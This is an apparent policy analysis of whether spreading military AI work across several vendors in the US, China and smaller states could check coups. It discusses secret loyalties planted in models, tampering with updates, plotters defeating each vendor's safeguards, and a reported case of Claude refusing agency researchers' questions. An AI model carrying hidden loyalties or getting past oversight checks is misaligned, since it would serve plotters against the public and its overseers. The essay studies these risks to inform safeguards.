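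Hegseth had allowed six months to remove Claude. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the Pentagon said it had stopped using all Anthropic products. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

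In November Michael claimed more narrowly that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The military has probably stopped using Claude in its operational systems, though it may still use it for other purposes.

### Eight companies, three frontier developers

| Company | What it mainly supplies | Trains its own frontier model? |
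|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT models | Yes |
| Google | Gemini models and cloud computing | Yes |
| SpaceX | Grok models, from SpaceXAI | Yes, but its place at the frontier is insecure |
| Nvidia | Chips and open-weight Nemotron models | No |
| Reflection | Open-weight models | No |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing and software | No |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing | No |
| Oracle | Cloud computing | No |

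Only three of the Pentagon's eight AI suppliers could serve as separate frontier vendors. The list of suppliers has doubled since July 2025, but the number of frontier developers on it has fallen from four to three. The developer no longer on the list had the top-ranked model on Artificial Analysis' index in November. Still, the Pentagon's classified work no longer depends on a single developer.

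The three remaining developers pass some of the tests of independence.

| Test | Result for OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Pass, since no one controls more than one of them |
| Base models | Pass, as far as anyone outside can tell |
| Inputs | Partial. Google and SpaceXAI have their own data centres, but all three depend on chips that TSMC makes |
| Control of deployment | Mostly fail. Palantir runs the platform for targeting, and the Pentagon runs GenAI.mil |
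| Common authority | Fail |

The failure on common authority is the most serious, and several events in 2026 show how much power the executive has over every developer. Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause applies to all of them. In October the Pentagon added model contract terms on "unbiased" AI. These give a vendor 15 business days to respond to a complaint about a model's output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Officials can treat a failure to comply as a breach of contract.

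The Commerce Department can act even faster. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. In response, Anthropic switched both off for every customer until the department lifted the order 18 days later (MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*). A president could use similar orders to disrupt a vendor that resisted him, although a copy already running on the military's own hardware might keep working.

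It is unclear whether the three developers' models do the same tasks. Michael says that Maven users like ChatGPT better than Claude, find Grok much faster than either, and benefit from different models on different missions. If the Pentagon gives each model the work it does best, every task could still depend on one vendor. The version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil mainly handles documents for planning, logistics and administration, work that wouldn't help anyone resist a coup. The Pentagon has not published each developer's share of the work, and frontier models do not yet direct most of its weapons, so nobody can say whether the Pentagon meets the working threshold of three independent vendors.

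### Whether more vendors make a refusal weaker

The Pentagon argues that having several vendors stops any one company from setting the rules for the military. This worry is reasonable even for someone concerned mainly about coups, since a chief executive who could withhold the army's only AI would have dangerous power. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he objects to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders can't be sure what it will allow.

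Critics fear that the government will use its power over vendors to punish dissent. Seventeen former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit in October that its ruling would let this and future administrations punish "any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Vendor diversity makes such punishment easier because another company can take over the work. Hegseth made this point to Anthropic when he mentioned his many other vendors.

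A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a president gives an unlawful order and needs more than half of the automated forces to obey it. Assume that each vendor's systems are equally likely to refuse, and that a refusal by one vendor's systems doesn't make a refusal by another's more or less likely. The percentages in the first column are made up.

| Chance that each vendor refuses (per cent) | Chance that the order fails with one vendor | With three vendors, if the president can move work between them | With three vendors holding fixed, equal shares |
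|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.8 | 10.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 80 | 80 | 51.2 | 89.6 |

If the president can reassign the work, he needs only one willing vendor, so the order fails only if all three refuse. Having three vendors then provides less protection than having one. If the shares are fixed, the order fails when any two refuse. Three vendors are then safer than one, but only if each is more likely than not to refuse. (This covers only orders from the top, not secret loyalties.)

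The assumption that vendors decide separately is also optimistic, because punishing one company for refusing may frighten the others. Anthropic could afford to refuse because the Pentagon was a small customer and the dispute made Claude better known. Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order, and in November Anthropic went public at a value of nearly $2 trillion. A start-up that depended on military contracts would find refusing much harder. However, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so some people inside the remaining vendors may be more willing to resist than Hegseth suggested.

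Anthropic refused a contract term, which is different from a model refusing an order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its usage policy on the government's version of Claude and could not directly see how the Pentagon used it. Anthropic's two restrictions therefore could not have stopped a coup already under way, though a model trained to refuse might have.

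But the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it riskier for a developer to train such a model. According to Steptoe, the court thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had since resolved the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the government could use the same reasoning against any contractor able to alter or withhold its product.

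The critics therefore seem right about the present arrangement, since a developer that trains a model to refuse unlawful orders gives the Pentagon a legal argument for excluding it. An "any lawful use" clause doesn't require anyone to help with a coup, as the Pentagon would point out, but it lets the executive decide what is lawful, at least until a court intervenes.

### How quickly the Pentagon can switch

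New AI companies say the military now brings them onto its secret and top-secret networks in less than three months, down from 18 months or longer, according to The Indian Express. This makes it easier for new vendors to enter and for the Pentagon to replace old ones.

Removing Claude took longer. The Pentagon needed just over seven months from Trump's order to its statement in October, missing its own deadline by more than a month. Staff and contractors told Reuters that they were reluctant to give Claude up because they thought it was better than the alternatives. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools are "not just plug and play".

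One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. But the official's main complaint was that GenAI.mil did not let users build AI agents or connect a model to their email, so the comparison is only weak evidence that Claude itself was better.

A delay of seven months would help protect against a coup, because a president would have to start replacing unwilling vendors well in advance, giving Congress, the courts and the press time to notice. But the next switch could be much faster because the replacements are already installed. When Hegseth expelled Anthropic, the Pentagon still had to bring other models onto its classified networks. If OpenAI refused an order tomorrow, Palantir might be able to move some of OpenAI's work to Grok or Gemini the same day.

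### What a credible balance would still require

The Pentagon would first have to reserve a share of its armed systems for each of several developers. Each developer's share should be less than half within each service and among the units near Washington. Having OpenAI supply the Army and Google supply the Navy would not be enough, because a coup would depend mostly on ground forces.

Vendors would also need protection against removal at will. American procurement law offers little, because the government can normally end a contract for its own convenience even if the vendor has done nothing wrong. Congress could require several months' notice, written reasons and an independent review before the Pentagon moved a vendor's share to anyone else.

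The Pentagon would still need the power to suspend a vendor immediately if hackers had taken over its systems. But a president who could suspend vendors freely could suspend the two that refused him and keep the one that obeyed. A workable rule might let the Pentagon suspend one vendor on its own authority but require a judge's approval to suspend a second while the first is still suspended.

These protections might force commanders to keep using a worse model, and a president would probably argue that they interfere with his power as commander-in-chief. The D.C. Circuit showed some sympathy for that kind of argument in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the Pentagon obtains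 AI during a war. Congress could limit these problems by applying fixed shares only to forces based in the United States.

The Pentagon needs a fourth frontier developer as a backup. Readmitting Anthropic would be the quickest way to add one, since its models have already run on classified networks. Contracts with every vendor could state that training a model to refuse plainly unlawful orders, such as an order to attack Congress, does not breach the contract or make the vendor a supply chain risk.

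### What Congress is likely to require

American law already lets the Pentagon favour a second AI vendor but doesn't require it to keep one. Under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, an agency can exclude a company from a competition to keep an alternative supplier. Under the rules for contracts that cover many future orders, agencies should generally prefer to make awards to several companies. Neither rule reserves a share of the force for each vendor or stops the Pentagon from dropping one.

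The annual defence bill is the main chance to change this. The House passed its version for the 2027 fiscal year by 219 votes to 206 in July (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). It would set up a programme to track and fix faults in the Pentagon's AI systems. The version that left committee in June also had a framework for approving and deploying new models faster (MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). Faster approval would help new vendors enter, but without protection against removal, it would also make existing vendors easier to replace.

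A separate Senate bill, S. 5601, would do more to expose tampering. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced it in September. It covers companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. Covered companies would have to report sabotage or manipulation of their models, within 72 hours if it posed an acute risk to national security (The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026)). This could help the Pentagon find a planted loyalty if someone inside the company knew about it and was willing to report it.

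None of these measures would reserve shares for different developers or limit the Pentagon's power to drop one. Negotiators were still working on the final defence bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Negotiators mostly reconcile provisions already in the House and Senate versions, so the chance of this year's bill requiring a balance between vendors is probably below 5 per cent.

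The chances should improve in 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers and the defence committees. A veto is also less of an obstacle to a defence bill than to most bills, because members of both parties want it to pass. Congress overrode Trump's veto of one in January 2021. Even so, lawmakers have mostly discussed the Anthropic dispute as a matter of competition, national security and fair treatment of a company, and have said little about coups. That makes a rule requiring the Pentagon to give notice and reasons before excluding an American AI company much more likely than fixed shares. The chance of such a rule by the end of 2028 might be one in four, and that of fixed shares perhaps one in twenty.

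## Feasibility in China

China has enough AI developers for its security forces to rely on several vendors. But the Communist Party commands all of these forces and has power over every developer, which limits what a balance between vendors could achieve.

### Nine developers and their owners

Akimitsu counted 164 frontier models for 2025, of which Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68, though few of those models were near the best. Nine Chinese companies look like plausible suppliers of a strong model of their own.

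| Developer | Ownership | Links to rivals or the state |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Private, under its founder's control | Tencent and a state AI fund have invested |
| Moonshot | Private, preparing to list | Alibaba and Tencent have invested |
| Alibaba | Listed | Part-owner of Moonshot |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Listed | City governments' funds invested before it listed |
| MiniMax | Listed | Tencent has invested |
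| Tencent | Listed | Investor in DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax |
| ByteDance | Private | A state-backed fund owns 1 per cent of a subsidiary |
| Xiaomi | Listed | Hired a leading DeepSeek researcher |
| Huawei | Owned by its employees, it says | Sells chips to its rivals |

DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026. Investors had to put their money into a partnership that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, manages, and they got no votes, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. The exception was a state AI fund, which invested directly and can vote. The fund put in only about $150 million of the $7.4 billion raised (Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* (2026)), and Liang kept about 84 per cent control (CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026)), so the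 fund can't outvote him.

In October DeepSeek raised about another $15 billion, with Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the largest investors, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. Some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions also took part, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. It is unclear what rights they got. DeepSeek has no routine duty to disclose such details, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*.

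Tencent has a stake in at least three of its rivals: Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* lists it among Moonshot's backers, and 王's *中國AI新星月之暗面拚IPO 騰訊加碼投資、估值40億美元* mentions its investment in MiniMax. The four companies are still separate vendors, since Tencent has no vote at DeepSeek and nothing suggests that it controls Moonshot or MiniMax.

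The developers have mostly been raising money and listing on stock markets instead of merging. DeepSeek's low prices could change that. Shares in MiniMax and Zhipu fell when DeepSeek released a cheap model in September.

Followers can keep up in China for much the same reasons as in California. DeepSeek has lost researchers to Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent, according to CIW. Most Chinese labs also publish their models' code and weights (Luong 2026, *Two Loops*), so rivals can study them closely.

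The companies may be less independent than they look. In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of misusing Claude. It alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had also secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot allegedly sent more than 23 million exchanges between May and July, and DeepSeek 12.1 million in two weeks of July, according to Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims*. If so, a ministry that used both companies' online services for the same task might sometimes have received Claude's answers from both. It could avoid this by running the published weights on its own computers.

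### What the security forces buy

The People's Liberation Army publishes some of its purchasing documents. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, and only 338 of them won more than one. Eleven of the fifteen most successful were state-owned or had ties to the defence sector.

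The PLA therefore spreads its AI contracts widely, but when its tenders name a language model, they usually name DeepSeek's. A Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025) described a dozen tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. If each tender were an order of equal size, the effective number of base models would be 1.2.

Thirteen tenders is a tiny sample, but a larger search suggests the same thing. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of documents in six months with requests for tools built on DeepSeek. That is still a small number, since the PLA's platform posts about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters could not verify all the tenders behind Cheung and Lau's study, according to The Jerusalem Post.

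Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Cheung and Lau found. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, whose computers run mainly on Huawei processors. The PLA's suppliers could therefore look diverse while most of them install the same model on the same chips.

Some units ask for more than one model. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a PLA laboratory that wanted sixteen Nvidia chips for research with both DeepSeek and Qwen. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training system that worked with "DeepSeek and other large models". These buyers seem to have wanted flexibility, but no published example shows the PLA dividing orders to prevent any one developer from controlling too much of the force.

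McFaul and Bresnick have read thousands of PLA documents but warn that they can't tell how widely the PLA uses AI. A purchase request may never lead to a delivery, and the most sensitive purchases are probably secret. A unit can also download DeepSeek without buying anything. Much of the evidence on named models dates from 2025, before Moonshot released Kimi K3, so the PLA's preferences may have changed.

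The PLA could probably bring in new vendors quickly, since CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes its use of prototypes and rapid purchasing. It may also be willing to use foreign models. Recorded Future (2025) judged it very likely that the PLA and its contractors had adapted foreign models for intelligence work.

Much less is public about the People's Armed Police, the paramilitary force for internal security, or the Ministry of State Security, which runs civilian intelligence. Cheung and Lau found ordinary police forces testing DeepSeek on surveillance video and case files. Most of these projects were pilots, and officers mainly used the model to draft documents.

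### Several forces, one commander

The PLA is the party's army, and its highest command is the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Until 1 January 2018, the Armed Police answered to both the commission and the civilian government, and local officials could call out units in their area. Since then it has answered only to the party leadership and the commission.

This change is useful evidence about whether the leadership wants rival forces. The counterweights De Bruin studied are outside the army's command, and the Armed Police was closer to that arrangement before 2018 than it is now. If Xi had mainly wanted a check on the generals, he would have had good reason to leave the Armed Police partly outside their command.

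He may have been more worried about civilian rivals. Zhou Yongkang, who oversaw the police and the courts until 2012, had gained so much influence over internal security that the party later lowered the rank of his old post. In 2015, a court sentenced Zhou to life in prison for corruption and leaking state secrets.

But Xi kept the Armed Police separate from the army, with its own commander and units, and the two civilian security ministries remain outside the commission. The leadership seems willing to keep several forces as long as they all answer only to Xi. It might accept several AI vendors on the same terms, but not vendors that could refuse his orders.

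### The party's hold on companies

| Lever | What it allows | Effect on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Party cells | Members inside a company can pass on instructions and report on managers | Small on its own |
| Licences | The internet regulator can keep a chatbot off the public market | Large for a company that needs customers |
| Data and security law | Officials can demand data, access and help with intelligence work | Large, and it applies to every developer |
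| Golden shares | A state investor gets a board seat or special rights for a tiny stake | Depends on the rights |
| Travel limits | Officials decide whether key staff may go abroad | Large for the people affected |

The best-known golden share is in ByteDance. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of its main Chinese subsidiary and received a board seat. The state fund's votes in DeepSeek give Beijing something similar, though its formal power there looks small.

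The travel limits are newer for private companies. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to leave the country (The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). By September some of their spouses and children needed it too, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). An official who wanted a founder to alter a model would have a lot of leverage over the founder.

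The same office can also reach all the companies at once. After Anthropic's accusations, the internet regulator reportedly summoned all seven developers before focusing on DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* (2026) says the regulator sent officials to both companies' offices to question executives and staff because it feared that military and police information had leaked to the United States.

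### Whether companies under one party are independent

Strictly, Chinese developers are not independent, because they fail the test of common authority. The Pentagon's vendors fail it too, but Anthropic refused the Pentagon, sued and won one of its two cases. A Chinese company has little prospect of doing that. In 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised financial regulators in a speech, and within two weeks they had halted the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant Group.

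If Xi ordered every developer to make its models obey him personally, several companies would probably protect the country no better than one. The companies might not see the order as a plot, since he already commands the party and the army.

Still, most people who might attempt a coup are not the leader. If Liang planted a secret loyalty in DeepSeek's models, it would not appear in Moonshot's merely because both companies have party cells. And if Anthropic's accusations are true, two leading developers sent police data to an American company for weeks before the regulator acted. The party may know less about what happens inside these companies than its formal powers suggest, so it has reason to want a second vendor.

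Relying on several vendors could also limit a ministry's power. A minister of state security who wanted hidden control of the army's drones would have to win over engineers at several companies, any of whom might report him.

Using several vendors helps against a disloyal general only if the weapons have a safeguard that he must remove. He can use drones from three companies if they all obey their local commander. But if the drones near Beijing need approval from the Central Military Commission before they attack, he has to defeat that check in each company's system.

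Suppose, for illustration, that each company has the same separate 5 per cent risk as before, and that there is also a 2 per cent chance that someone with authority over all of them compromises them all at once. The chance that a plotter controls at least half the force is then 6.9 per cent with one vendor and 2.7 per cent with three equal vendors. Most of that 2.7 per cent comes from the shared risk.

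So Chinese developers should count as several vendors when the threat is a plot inside one company, but as a single vendor when the threat is the party leader or anyone who gains his power over them. Like Saddam Hussein's guard units, they would protect only against the ruler's subordinates.

### Too few chips to go round

Chips may limit the number of Chinese developers more than money does. Liang complained that he could get less than a tenth of the Huawei chips he needed. American export controls are one cause of the shortage, and Beijing has added to it by discouraging purchases of foreign chips. Trump said Beijing had broadly refused to let companies buy Nvidia's H200, according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*.

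Chinese chipmakers had 41 per cent of the country's market for AI accelerators by May 2026 (The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*). Huawei is the most important of them. DeepSeek's V4 runs on Huawei's chips (The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026)), and Zhipu reportedly trains on them. DeepSeek is also building programming tools for these chips (trend's *DeepSeek erhält 12 Mrd. Dollar für KI-Entwicklung*), which could lead other developers to use them too.

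Alibaba designs its own AI chips, so the army could avoid relying on Huawei alone. But Chinese chip designers have few alternatives to SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, which cannot buy the EUV machines that the most advanced factories use.

Illicit supplies don't seem large enough to help much. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $1.7 million. Those chips might supply a military laboratory, but they are less than 0.03 per cent of the 200,000 that Liang wanted. The real total is surely higher, since C4ADS counted only chips that appeared in contracts.

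A government that rationed chips would have to choose between fewer strong developers and more weak ones. With 400,000 chips, it could give 200,000 each to two developers or 50,000 each to eight. Having two strong developers would help China compete with the United States, but having eight would be better for a balance among domestic vendors, because vendors that check one another need to be similar in ability but don't need to match OpenAI.

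Beijing seems more likely to favour the race, since it treats AI as part of its rivalry with Washington. It could concentrate resources without a formal merger by giving most of the chips to DeepSeek and one or two other developers.

Huawei is an awkward supplier for a balance among several AI vendors, because it also trains models. In 2025 it denied an anonymous group's claim that one of its models copied Alibaba's Qwen. The main danger is that someone inside Huawei might tamper with a software update that several vendors' systems install.

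### How likely a balance is

A limited balance among AI vendors, enough to protect the leadership from any single company, ministry or general, is feasible in China. The country has enough developers, and the party could force them to open their models and training data to one another's auditors more easily than Washington could force American developers to. A balance that could stop the party leader is not feasible under the present system.

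Even limited vendor diversity may not come about. There is perhaps a one in four chance that by 2030 the PLA's armed systems will use at least three Chinese base models, with none of them used in half the force or more. If this happens, it will more likely be because units preferred different models than because anyone planned it. The leadership might keep such a plan secret, so outsiders could miss it.

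A deliberate balance would look more likely if tenders required a second system to use a different base model, or if software updates for the army and the Armed Police were controlled separately. Even the limited balance would be in doubt if the state pooled its chips in one training programme or the PLA made DeepSeek its standard model. Purchasing records could not show that the leader himself faced a check, which would require a court or legislature able to stop his orders and forces willing to obey that body.

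## Feasibility in small and middle states

Most countries have no frontier AI developer, so their security forces must either buy AI from abroad or use weaker domestic models. A state that buys from abroad needs vendors independent enough to check one another, and it needs those vendors' home governments not to cut off its access.

A small or middle state could use OpenAI and Google to check each other, because the two companies are separate enough. But the US government has legal power over both, and buying from more American companies would not lower the risk that it cuts the state off in a crisis.

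### Recent cut-offs

| Date | Who acted | What stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | US government | Ukraine's access to American intelligence and some commercial satellite images | About a week |
| July 2025 | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | Email and other services at Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which Russia's Rosneft has a large stake | About a week |
| June 2026 | US government | Foreign use of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days |
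| November 2026 | US government | Unlicensed sales of advanced chips to six countries, with exceptions | Still in force |

In the Nayara case, an American company cut off an Indian customer because of European rules. Microsoft restored the services after Nayara sued.

The US government's June 2026 order is the closest precedent for a cut-off of military AI. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm and did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic disabled both models the same day. South Korea's internet security agency had gained access to Mythos nine days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*. The order barred the agency from the newest version.

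A small or middle state would not have kept its access by using an American cloud company's data centre on its own soil. The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic's Fable 5. Here's why* reported that Amazon had confirmed Anthropic asked it to revoke access in every region. When Washington relaxed the order, about 100 US organisations got Mythos 5 back several days before anyone else, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

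*US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5* reports that Washington also told OpenAI that month to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. If so, Washington restricted the newest models of two of the three leading developers within weeks of each other.

Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that no published standard specifies which test results lead to which restrictions. Officials might restrict only models that let an adversary do something new, which would make such orders rare, or any model with a sensitive ability, which could cover nearly every frontier model. Either way, a foreign army should expect the supply of the strongest models to be the least reliable. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout.

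### Several vendors from one ally

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with NATO's communications and information agency to help protect the alliance's networks. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. At the prices Zvi gives for Google's Gemini 4 Neon ($3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens), that many tokens would cost between $0.9 million and $4.5 million a month. NATO may pay a different price, but renting a frontier model costs far less than training one.

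The agency's director, Dylan Browne, said NATO would use what it learns to "evaluate competing solutions". Adding Google or Anthropic would make NATO safer against a fault at OpenAI, but not against an order from the US government. The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity* notes that national cybersecurity agencies in France, Germany and Poland also work with OpenAI, so such an order could affect much of Europe at once.

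Washington would have good reason not to cut off NATO's core institutions, since it also relies on the alliance's networks, but a single member in a dispute with the White House has less protection.

### Vendors from rival blocs

A state could instead buy from countries that are unlikely to act together. India has long done this with ordinary weapons, and its air force flies Russian, French and American aircraft.

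Suppliers don't always let customers buy from their rivals. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 after G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment. The United States still has leverage over the United Arab Emirates, because a November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going there unless only preapproved entities are involved, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

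Small and middle states can also build on open-weight models. In September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Emirates could therefore combine American chips with a Chinese base model without buying anything from Alibaba.

Reema Bhattacharya of the consultancy Verisk Maplecroft says most Asian governments want to avoid choosing sides. She adds that full self-sufficiency in AI is not realistic for most of them in the near term (quoted in TAG24, *Trump administration touts South Korea data center deal as win*).

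### Open-weight models on the state's own hardware

France's defence ministry has shown that a large force can run open-weight models itself. Since December 2024 it has offered its staff GenIAl, a set of chat, translation and summarising tools that run on its own infrastructure. The ministry regularly replaces the models behind GenIAl, which had passed 100,000 users by the end of 2025, according to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI*. GenIAl is mostly used for office work, and changing the model inside a weapon would take much more testing.

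South Korea may get something similar from the American start-up Reflection. In March 2026 Reflection and the retail group Shinsegae signed a memorandum of understanding for a 250-megawatt data centre to serve Korean companies and public agencies. Reflection would supply the chips, models and engineering, and Shinsegae the land, power and financing (Reflection AI and Shinsegae Group, *Reflection and Shinsegae Group to Build Korean Sovereign AI Factory*, 2026). Reflection's chief executive said Korea could "control, audit and evolve" the infrastructure on its own terms.

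That is true of the weights once Korea has them. But if Reflection's engineers run the system, the American government could still order them home, so Korea would need its own staff to take over. Korea would also depend on American companies for replacement chips.

According to National Law Review, the November chip rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their data centre later serves Chinese companies above the rule's limit. A state that runs a downloaded Chinese model for its own army should not trigger the rule, because no Chinese company would be using the chips.

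### A national champion

France's national AI champion is Mistral, founded in 2023. On 16 December 2025 the defence ministry signed a framework agreement that lets all the armed forces, and bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, use Mistral's models and services. The agreement runs for three years, and the ministry has not disclosed its value, according to The Insider's *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI*. Mistral promised to run its products on French infrastructure and to fine-tune models on defence data (CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*).

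According to *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026), the work already includes drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running Pendragon, a robotic unit.

Washington can't order Mistral to switch off a model on a French military server, though Mistral also relies on Nvidia chips. Using Mistral means giving up some capability, since it has never led Epoch AI's index. Other countries gain a welcome vendor from outside the United States and China, but Mistral could become the only vendor French forces use. France's arms procurement agency is reviewing its contracts to require open architectures that can take in AI from start-ups and from the armed forces ministry's own AI agency (La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026)). That would make Mistral easier to replace, provided France has another capable developer.

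South Korea started with more developers. In 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build national models that would perform at least 95 per cent as well as the world's best. The three remaining teams are LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026)). The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud amid allegations that the company had used foreign technology (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026)).

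SK Telecom's consortium says its model slightly outscored DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model from August 2025, in mathematics and coding (Computer Weekly, *South Korea debuts foundation model in sovereign AI push*). But in July 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, conceded that Korea's models were not good enough to deal with AI-assisted cyber threats (The Korea Times, *Korea to launch sovereign AI for cybersecurity this year*, 2026).

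The Korean government plans to start a separate frontier project in March 2027. It would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in return for equity, including 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 Nvidia chips, and companies would have to match its investment. The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026) says the aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models. The state's contribution is roughly what Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI for five weeks of computing once all the capacity is delivered.

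Spending that much to match a model anyone can download looks wasteful if only capability matters. A state that wants vendors with separate base models would still benefit, because the Korean model would have a different origin from the downloadable one.

Korea could end up with fewer vendors. The ministry plans to choose one lead developer by tender, perhaps in February (The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*), and one option is a single company that pools the country's best developers. The existing competition would continue with two finalists. But Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University warns in The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) that users may prefer the frontier model if it succeeds, which would weaken the case for funding both. Korea could then go from five candidates to one supplier,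 even though the world would gain a stronger developer.

Korea could avoid this by reserving part of its forces for the two finalists' models. These models would be weaker but could still guard buildings and refuse unlawful orders.

### A pooled regional developer

Several states could share the cost of a developer that none of them controls. OpenEuroLLM, a small European version, brings together 20 companies, universities and computing centres. It began work in 2025 with €37.4 million, about 1 per cent of what Seoul plans to invest. An article from The Register, reposted on SoylentNews, mentions another effort by companies in several countries to build tools like Mythos.

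Airbus shows that European governments can pool a strategic industry, but the company took more than 30 years to deliver more aircraft than Boeing in a single year. A pooled AI developer would have to catch up much faster.

The main attraction of a consortium is that a prime minister who wanted to build a secret loyalty into the model would have to get it past the other members' engineers. But the members could also vote to cut off a member's access, so each should hold a full copy of the weights. Each army would still need another vendor with a different base model.

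### Three forces, three foreign models

Suppose the army has 45 per cent of a state's automated systems, the gendarmerie (a militarised police force) has 30 per cent and the presidential guard has 25 per cent. The army uses an American model in an American cloud, and the gendarmerie uses a French model in a French cloud. The guard runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers. No force has half the systems, and the effective number of vendors is 2.8.

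| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Pass, if no shareholder controls two of the developers |
| Base models | Pass, if each developer trained its own |
| Inputs | Partial, since all three probably run on Nvidia chips made by TSMC |
| Control of deployment | Pass, if each force controls its own updates |
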